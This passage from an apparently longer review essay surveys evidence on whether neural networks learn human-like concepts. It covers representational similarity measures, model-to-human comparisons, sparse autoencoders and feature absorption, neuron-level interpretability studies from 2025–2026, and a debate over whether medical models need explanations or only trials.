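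These measures can give very different results for the same two systems. Suppose both systems compare four dogs and four cars. Each group has a large black one, a large white one, a small black one and a small white one. Both systems put every dog at a distance of 10 from every car. Within a group, both use a distance of 3 for items that differ in colour and size. The first system uses 1 for a difference in colour alone and 2 for a difference in size alone, and the second swaps these two values.

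| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Three most similar items (k = 3) | 100% |
| Single most similar item (k = 1) | 0% |
| Correlation of all 28 distances | 0.99 |
| Correlation of the 6 distances among dogs | 0.50 |
| Same odd one out, all 56 triplets | 86% |
| Same odd one out, the 4 triplets of dogs | 0% |

The two systems classify exactly the same things as dogs but differ on which dogs are alike. The overall scores obscure this difference because most pairs and triplets include both a dog and a car.

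Even perfect agreement on every row wouldn't show that two networks have the same units, since mixing size with brightness in the ball example leaves all the distances unchanged.

### Models compared with each other

In 2024, Huh and colleagues, who expect capable networks to converge, compared 78 image models. The models that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. They then gave Wikipedia captions to language models and the matching pictures to image models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the image models. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or poor alignment.

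Later work has asked whether the trend is real. One difficulty is that unrelated representations don't score zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the expected scores when researchers match the items at random:

- CKA: √(P₁P₂)/(n − 1)
- Nearest-neighbour overlap: k/(n − 1)

Here n is the number of items, and P₁ and P₂ are the effective numbers of directions in which the two representations vary. With 1,024 items and 200 directions in each representation, the expected CKA is about 0.20. If larger models use more directions, their CKA can rise without a real increase in similarity. The expected overlap of ten neighbours is about 0.01, regardless of model size. Deeper models also have an advantage on any measure, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

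Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both problems. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, repeat the comparison many times, and find the score τ that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed. They then rescale a real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.25, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.20.

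They applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

This test uses only 1,024 pictures, however, so the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some may have little to do with the original picture. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For a picture of a car, an image model might then find cars in the same pose, while a language model might find captions about the same make. With 15 million items, the overlap between one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of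 image models or of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections.

When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the collection, the overlap between image and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. They take this to mean that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. However, some of their own results suggest that the models share the details about as well as the categories. With long captions, agreement between image and language models within single categories reached 77–85% of the agreement between image models. Between whole categories, it reached about 84% (0.79 compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models).

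*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap covers only close items and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all the items and depends on distances. The paper therefore compares *minimum spanning trees*, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Agreement on these links also grew with model size, even after the correction, but it grew less when the shared links had to have similar lengths. At one of the strict settings, a link whose length differs by 10% between two models counts for almost nothing, so the weaker growth is more informative than the lower scores.

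Shi and colleagues found that the spanning trees add little. Every such tree must link each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up about 88% of those the models share. They also found that the correction can create a trend. Its threshold depends on the layers with the most effective directions, which may not be the ones that match best. For three sizes of the language model LLaMA, the rank correlation between size and CKA was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after. When they fixed the layers in advance, the corrected CKA still rose with size in all four model families they tested.

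The nearest-neighbour trend isn't secure either, because it can reverse when an easily missed preprocessing step is left out. Huh and colleagues cap extreme values before comparing representations. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for one family of language models, using layers halfway through the networks, the rank correlation between model size and neighbour overlap changed from 0.84 to −0.92. The correlation between size and CKA changed from 0.70 to −1.00.

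Newer models also don't clearly continue the trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including several stronger than any in the 2024 study. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the stronger models were no more similar to image models than the old trend predicted for weaker models, and their similarity seemed to level off. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks of language prediction and common sense.

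Similarity between models can also come from the training method rather than the world. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear autoencoders from different starting weights. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs met the study's standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they were trained on. With the penalty, the pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples. This is another case of the change-of-coordinates problem, in which the penalty determines the coordinates. The effect was weaker in larger image classifiers, where all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours without the penalty when they had enough data.

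*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says that researchers don't agree on what models are converging to. There is strong evidence that separately trained models resemble each other more than chance would explain, but much weaker evidence that they will keep growing more alike until they share one representation.

### Models compared with people

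Two image models could agree perfectly with each other and both differ from people, so researchers also have to test people. The largest comparisons use about 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements that people made about 1,854 everyday objects.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same triplets to GPT-3.5, a language model, and Gemini Pro Vision, which also takes images. GPT-3.5 got written descriptions of the objects and Gemini got photographs. The researchers then fitted 66 numbers per object, none negative and most close to zero, to predict the choices, separately for each model and for people. Each of the 66 positions is a dimension, often with an obvious meaning such as "food-related".

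| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted by the 66 dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible, since answers vary | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that are easy to name | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 | 42 | – |

The overlap is substantial, and it extends to brain activity. Du and colleagues compared the dimensions with scans of people looking at photographs. In one analysis, Gemini's dimensions matched the scans about 85% as well as the human dimensions did, and GPT-3.5's about 60% as well.

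But the threshold for a match was low: a correlation above 0.4, and at 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. People had dimensions for red and black, but neither model did. This is unsurprising for GPT-3.5, whose descriptions mostly concerned what kind of thing each object was, but more surprising for Gemini, whose input included the colours. The models also had separate dimensions for some groups that people tend to combine, such as vegetables and other food.

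Some image classifiers differ from people in another way, by relying more on how objects look. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They calculated its odd-one-out choices from a late layer and fitted dimensions to those choices. The correlation between its similarity table and the human one was 0.55. People's dimensions mostly concerned what an object is or what it is for, while many of the network's concerned how it looks. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did.

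Mahner and colleagues checked what the network's dimensions meant by making heat maps, generating images that scored highly on them, and changing colours, shapes and backgrounds. The dimensions looked sensible in these checks, but comparing them with people's dimensions revealed problems. The network's "animal" dimension was also high for cages and mesh, and very low for some animals.

Compared with people, GPT-3.5 therefore relied too little on appearance, and the image networks relied on it too much. This makes it hard to place both on a single path towards human concepts, and suggests that a model's training data matters a lot. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with about 4,442 words. Language models matched people's ratings well for properties unrelated to the senses or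 movement, but poorly for properties tied to movement. Training on images helped.

In the most direct test of whether better models become more human, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that an image model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well it matched human judgements. The training data and objective mattered much more. The models matched human judgements well for food and animals, but not for royal and sports-related objects.

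Researchers improved the match between networks and people by fitting a linear transformation of each network's representation to one set of human judgements. The transformed representations also agreed better with people on two other sets, so the networks had apparently learned much of the information that people use but combined it differently. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) extends this kind of training to judgements at several levels of detail. These results favour training networks on human concepts over expecting them to develop those concepts on their own.

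Researchers also disagree about whether models make finer or coarser distinctions than people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how much detail each keeps, and argues that language models favour compression while people keep finer distinctions. People also compress, but they keep what they are likely to need. Someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only a "big scary dog near kids". The paper notes that its measures don't capture everything about human abstraction. Du and colleagues' models have a separate dimension for vegetables, which seems to be a finer distinction than people make, so the answer may depend on the measure.

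The measured similarity between machine and human concepts also depends on how researchers question the model. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), a language model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variance in distances based on people's own odd-one-out choices, but only 69% in distances based on people's ratings of pairs. Feature lists from the model accounted for 78% and 89%, respectively. A single score therefore can't show how similar a model's concepts are to people's in general.

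GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro Vision and VGG-16 are also far behind the best models of 2026, which may match people better or worse. Researchers still use the odd-one-out task, for instance in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), an attempt to bring multimodal models closer to dimensions derived from behaviour.

### Whether models use what they share

Similarity scores describe a model's representation but don't show whether the rest of the network uses it. A model's answers can even imply different similarities from those in its own representation. Du and colleagues compared two similarity tables for Qwen2-VL, a model that takes text and images. One came from its odd-one-out answers and the other from distances inside its image-processing part. The tables' correlation was only 0.38. The answers matched people fairly well (0.70), but the internal distances did not (0.42).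 Studying only the answers would therefore have made the image representation seem more human than it is.

Agreement on answers is also weak evidence of shared reasons. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each odd-one-out choice. In a sizable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice because of different dimensions. This method comes closer than a similarity score to testing which dimensions the network uses, but the researchers removed the dimensions from their own fitted summary, not from the network itself.

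*Model stitching* gives better evidence that one network can use what another has learned. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer, and check whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues describe an image model connected to a language model by a single linear layer, which was enough for the language model to caption pictures and answer questions about them. The language model could evidently use information from the image model, but this doesn't show which parts of that information the image model itself relies on, or whether those parts correspond to human concepts. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the network.

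## What researchers find inside trained networks

To intervene on a concept, researchers first have to find it in the network. They can search for each concept on a list of human concepts, but this misses anything not on the list. They can also use an algorithm to split the network's activity into pieces and name the pieces afterwards. This can find things that aren't on any list, but a person or a language model still has to choose the names, and will tend to choose familiar ones.

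### Searching from a list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) worked from a list in *Network Dissection*. They compared single units in image networks with about 1,200 concepts that people had labelled in pictures. For each unit, they marked the places where its activity was in its top 0.5%, then measured how well these places matched each concept:

overlap = area covered by both / area covered by either

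A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if their overlap, the number of pixels they share divided by the number that either covers, was above 0.04. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels across the whole collection and dogs also cover 1,000. Sharing 77 pixels is enough to make the unit a "dog detector", because 77/(1,000 + 1,000 − 77) ≈ 0.04, even though more than 92% of the pixels it marks aren't part of a dog. The threshold is low partly because of the method. A unit marks only 0.5% of the total area, so its overlap with a concept that covers 5% can't exceed 0.1. But someone who reads only the label "dog detector" won't know how loose the match is.

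Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, looked for directions instead of single units. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher does the following:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from one layer's representation. The direction that separates them is the *concept activation vector* for stripes.
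3. Work out whether moving each zebra picture's representation slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra", and count how often it would.

Network dissection checks only coactivation, the weaker of Freiesleben's two tests for a represented concept. Concept activation vectors come closer to his other test, functional role, because they measure an effect on the network's output. But the direction that stands for a concept depends on the pictures used to find it. If most of the striped things in those pictures are animals, moving towards "stripes" may also mean moving towards "animal", and the zebra score could rise for that reason. A classifier can also find some direction for almost any set of pictures, so Kim and colleagues compare each result with results from random sets.

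Freiesleben concluded in 2023 that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, but that the evidence was against their storing concepts in individual units. Most researchers at the time agreed with him on that second point.

### Superposition

Many units seemed to respond to unrelated things, and researchers call such units *polysemantic*. One in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which each feature has its own combination of units. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three units, where 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread.

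Even two units can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- cat: (1, 0)
- chair: (−0.5, 0.87)
- bread: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off a concept, the network multiplies each unit's value by the concept's number for that unit and adds the results. A cat gives a reading of 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for the other two concepts, so setting negative readings to zero leaves only "cat". But a cat on a chair sets the units to 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for "cat" and "chair" both fall to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. Real representations have thousands of dimensions, so they have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions.

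If networks work like this, a researcher who studies one unit at a time will see only fragments of many concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers need a tool that can find the directions before anyone knows what they mean.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites a representation x as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It does this in two steps:

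f = g(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The *encoder* turns x into f, a list of how strongly each feature is present. W_enc, b_enc and b are learned numbers, and g usually sets negative values to zero. The *decoder* multiplies each dictionary item (a column of W_dec) by its strength and adds them up to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared distance penalises reconstruction errors. The sum is the *sparsity penalty*, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once. The dictionary items have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the items longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer SAEs have no sparsity penalty and keep only the strongest few features.

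One layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, represents each token with 2,304 numbers. A typical sparse autoencoder (SAE) for that layer has 16,384 features, about 80 of which are active at a time. Researchers name each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest, or ask a language model to do so. The SAE's training loss doesn't measure whether a feature makes sense to people. Researchers hope that the network's own concepts are sparse, and that the set of features that describes the layer's activity most compactly will therefore include them.

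### When "starts with S" misses a snake

The most economical dictionary can be the wrong one, even when the network has exactly the concepts that a researcher expects. Suppose that a network has perpendicular directions for "starts with S" and "snake", each of length 1. It represents "sun" by the first direction alone, and "snake" by the sum of the two. Two dictionaries can both reconstruct these words perfectly:

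| Dictionary | Strengths for "sun" | Strengths for "snake" | Penalty for "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S", and "snake" by itself | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| "Starts with S", and both directions combined | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training favours a feature that combines "snake" with "starts with S" because it has a lower penalty than two separate features. The encoder can then switch off the "starts with S" feature for snakes by subtracting the snake direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2025) calls this *feature absorption*. Someone who looked at the strongest examples of the "starts with S" feature would see a list of words starting with S and name it accordingly, without seeing that it doesn't fire on "snake".

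Better training won't reliably fix this, because the misleading dictionary has the lower loss. More data may not help either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that training SAEs on more data did not consistently reduce absorption, and that SAEs trained on less data often did better.

Dictionaries also leave things out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's representation with a leading SAE's reconstruction of it usually made a language model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that this seemed true but that the conversion to computing power is hard to get right. Newer SAEs may do better. Whatever a dictionary leaves out goes unnamed, and that could easily include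 concepts that people lack.

### Features from a random network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might find sensible features that come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* by training SAEs on language models whose weights were random. The features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models, according to an automated score.

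A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find a feature for the word "snake" even in a random network, because the network still gives similar numbers to each occurrence of the word. A trained network may have the same simple features along with others that it did learn, so its SAE features aren't necessarily meaningless. But a feature's sensible name isn't evidence that the network learned the concept or uses it.

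### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the network's real concepts, retraining it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds. For one large SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

Ghosh and colleagues asked what happens with different amounts of data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired off the features of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature had a *counterpart* if both pairings chose the same partner for it. It was *shared* if the directions were also close, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both cases. These are the results for two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B:

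| Training tokens | Counterpart, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Counterpart, ReLU | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

At 25 to 50 million tokens, the smaller SAEs were already close to the reference on many functional measures, such as how well their reconstructions preserved the model's predictions. Yet more than half of their features weren't shared. Two SAEs can therefore perform almost equally well with different features, much as two networks can make the same predictions with different hidden units.

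Finding a counterpart for a feature in another SAE is weak evidence that the two features mean the same thing. In one pair with moderately similar directions, the smaller SAE's feature responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a closely matched pair, both features responded to comparatives such as "more … than".

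The disagreement between dictionaries has some structure. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that SAE features span similar spaces even in different language models. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie within a few regions of the space that do recur. The network may determine the region while the SAE determines the directions inside it, as with size and brightness in the ball example. A feature that recurs across dictionaries is more likely to be something the network has, although an SAE could make the same mistake every time, as it would with "snake".

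In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) changed the size of the dictionary instead. When they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the larger dictionary's features, and many of these split into parts. A feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". All four are human concepts, but whether "Einstein" counts as one unit or three depends on the dictionary size a researcher picks.

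### Known concepts and supervised probes

Researchers can check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against known answers if they choose the concepts themselves. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues generated 382,459 sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They made some values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often than chance to test whether the methods would confuse them.

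The researchers scored each method by how strongly its best single feature correlated with each concept. Probes trained on the labels did much better than SAEs until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods for anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for. One kind of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, was equally accurate at every level of correlation but generally scored lower than probes.

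Most SAE features depended on only one of the four concepts. But each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to detect it as well as it could. When the researchers changed the feature that best matched a concept, the model's behaviour often changed for other concepts too, even though the features barely interfered with each other's effects. A feature can therefore appear specific to one concept on the coactivation test and still influence others.

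### When theory says an SAE will succeed

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give three conditions for an SAE to recover the true features, in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*:

- The true features are extremely sparse.
- The SAE itself activates few features at a time.
- The dictionary has enough features.

A builder can arrange the last two conditions, but the first depends on the network and its data. If each input involves only one feature, the inputs for different features lie along separate lines, and an algorithm can find each feature's direction from its line. But the word "snake" always starts with S, so no input has the snake direction without the direction for starting with S.

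Human concepts are especially likely to cause this problem because people arrange many of them in hierarchies. Every snake is a reptile and an animal, and "snake" is also a noun and an English word. If the network represents all of these, several features will be active together whenever the word "snake" appears.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will end up with the same features as one trained on all of it, if both have unlimited data and the training succeeds. But the theorem also assumes that the features are identifiable, and more data can't make them so.

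### Why the neuron axes may be special

In 2025 and 2026, several groups went back to studying single neurons, based on an argument that starts with how language models are built. Most are transformers, in which each layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of hidden units usually called neurons. The MLP applies an *activation function* to each neuron separately. It then multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the results to the *residual stream*, a running total that later layers take as input.

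Mixing units before the activation function changes what the layer computes, so the change-of-coordinates argument applies only to mixing done afterwards, which the next set of weights can undo. Take the units s and b from the ball example, and an activation function that sets negative values to zero. It turns s = 1 and b = −1 into s = 1 and b = 0. The mixed units for the same ball are u = 0 and v = 1.41. Neither is negative, so the function doesn't change them, and converting them back gives s = 1 and b = −1. In 2017, Bau and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of units matters when they rotated a layer's units and far fewer of them matched a concept.

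This pushes training toward some coordinates over others, but it doesn't guarantee that one neuron holds one concept, let alone a human one. The residual stream has no activation function of this kind, so its coordinates are less special. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) therefore expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where saving space matters more, but not in the neurons, where overlapping features would cause too much noise.

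### A hundred neurons for grammar

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a small set of neurons can account for a particular behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 458,752 MLP neurons, unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". The model should continue with "have" rather than "has", so it has to keep track of the secretaries and ignore the cars. The experiment went like this:

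1. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the preference for the right verb, using 300 pairs of sentences.
2. They kept only the neurons with the largest contributions and set all the others to their average activity.
3. They measured how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs. If the full model prefers "have" by 4 points, the fully averaged model by 0 and the reduced model by 3.8, the score is 3.8/4 = 0.95.
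4. They also did the reverse, averaging out only the chosen neurons to see whether the preference disappeared.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and with about 200 both scores were close to perfect. These counts treat the same neuron at two places in a sentence as two. A similar number of SAE features was needed for the same job.

Earlier researchers had found that neurons gave far less compact descriptions, partly because they measured the MLP's output after the weights had mixed the neurons together. Measured this way, the set had to be about 100 times larger. The network was the same in both cases, so it seemed tangled partly because of the coordinates researchers chose.

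Because Arora and colleagues intervened on the neurons, their result is much stronger evidence of a functional role than a list of passages where a neuron fires. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of a given city's state. The researchers found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from the city to the state, and changing their activity changed the answer. But people chose both tasks and built them around human concepts. A small set of neurons can also carry out a step without each neuron having a meaning that a person could state.

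### One main job per neuron

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped popularise the idea that neurons mix unrelated jobs, but now thinks the evidence was misread. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative can count as two clean poles.

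In 2023, by contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He credits better tools and more modern models for the change. The share also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron detected "iy" early in training, then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a single concept that expanded, though someone who saw only the final examples could reasonably count two. He warns that the number also changes with how many weak activations are included, and wants people to treat it as a rough guide.

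His reanalysis of InceptionV1 bears more directly on what produces human concepts. In the original network, almost none of the units in the last layer were readable. He retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of those units easy to interpret. If others confirm this, whether a network's units match human concepts depends heavily on inductive bias, which a developer can change without labelling anything.

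Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. People can see and describe a V shape, but nobody was looking for one, so for years the unit seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture. It is a small example of a machine concept that became a human one once somebody described it.

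Other researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, while Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, puts the share of the best models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

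### How many neurons a prediction needs

In a companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined another Qwen model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, such as one that fires for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes.

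inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In every family of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
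| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Counting neurons doesn't test whether they have clear meanings, and inneratom-ai has not yet published a check of the 90% estimate. If 286,000 neurons contribute to one prediction and 90% of them have clear meanings, 28,600 do not. The other 257,400 are still too many for a person to read, so understanding each neuron wouldn't by itself show how the model reached its answer. Caruana's readmission model had a similar problem, because each of its 4,400 charts was readable but there were too many for a person to take in.

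### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the text that makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description of those inputs doesn't include the name.

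Researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is narrower than it may seem, because it doesn't rule out neurons that contribute one concept in one passage and an unrelated concept in another. "John" is also an odd sort of concept, since the hacker's tool and the evangelist share only that name. People can understand such a unit immediately, but they wouldn't normally group things that way.

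Shone and Dunlap also studied how models store facts, which seem to be spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be made of parts that people can understand.

### Where the names come from

Language models now write most descriptions of features and neurons because there are far too many for people to describe. Other language models then grade the descriptions, usually by using them to predict where the neuron fires. Tigges and colleagues report that a judge was 95% accurate when it had to distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text.

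However, a description of a neuron can score well against random text even if it is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to long, legless animals, and 90% of the passages where it fires are about snakes and 10% about eels. A language model will probably call it a "snake" neuron. If half the test passages make the neuron fire and the rest are random, the description "snakes" will be right for 90% of the first half and almost all of the second, or about 95% overall. This test can't distinguish a neuron for snakes from one for a broader concept that people have no everyday word for, but a test with passages about eels, worms and lizards could.

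Tigges and colleagues also ran harder tests. They used each description to predict a neuron's activity token by token, then replaced the real activity with the predictions. Where the neurons fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching them off. Their language-model agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. A merely fashionable label would be unlikely to pass these tests. But the missing 27% may include the parts of a neuron's behaviour that don't fit a familiar name, or it may only reflect poor descriptions.

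The choice of training data can also make features look more human without making them a better account of the network. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a random sample of activations with SAEs trained on one chosen to be as varied as possible. Language models could describe the features from the varied sample better in 79% of matched comparisons. But those SAEs reconstructed the representation less accurately, so choosing the SAE with the best descriptions would often mean choosing the less faithful one.

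When people know the concept they want, labelled examples still seem to work best. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Using these neurons to steer the model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. This suggests that networks contain usable versions of many human concepts, but that the nearest neuron often covers slightly different cases from the concept people had in mind.

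Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise SAEs, has since moved away from trying to break a whole model into readable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. Some of these tools translate that activity directly into text, so their findings are expressed in words people already have.

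## Whether people need to understand the concepts

It may not matter much if some of a model's concepts have no name. People rely on many things they can't explain, such as drugs that trials have shown to work. Some philosophers think people should judge medical models the same way. Others reply that models are less dependable than drugs outside the conditions of a trial, and that testing can't answer every question people need to ask about a model.

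### The case for trials instead of explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should hold models to the same standards of evidence as other treatments, preferably through randomised trials. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) sets out London's reasoning. Medicine often finds treatments that work before anyone learns why. People took aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. Evidence-based medicine, the leading approach to clinical evidence, ranks trials above accounts of biological mechanisms, because a plausible mechanism is only indirect evidence that a treatment helps. London thinks explanations of models can also mislead, since models learn associations and doctors often don't know which ones are causal.

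Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, which they can often pursue more directly. Someone worried about discrimination, for instance, can compare a model's errors across groups and collect better data for the groups it serves badly.

London's standard is stricter than the accuracy tests that the pneumonia models passed. A trial would compare patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors didn't, and count how many in each group died. If doctors followed the asthma rule and sent home patients who then died, those deaths would count against the model, no matter how high its AUC was.

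People who can read a model may still miss its faults. Grote cites experiments in which people had trouble spotting errors even in fairly simple readable models, because they had too much information to take in.

Some researchers who study the insides of networks have also become less ambitious about understanding them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and now works directly on practical safety problems, using experiments to measure its progress.

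### Why a model's results may not transfer

Grote's main reply is that a model's measured performance transfers less well to new settings than a drug's effect does. If a drug trial includes enough people from every relevant group, the size of the effect often carries over to ordinary practice, although philosophers dispute how far. A model's performance also depends on things like cameras and record-keeping, so it can change even between two hospitals in the same city.

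One model for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than expert ophthalmologists under training conditions, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it couldn't grade. Researchers also examined networks that diagnosed COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays and found that many relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

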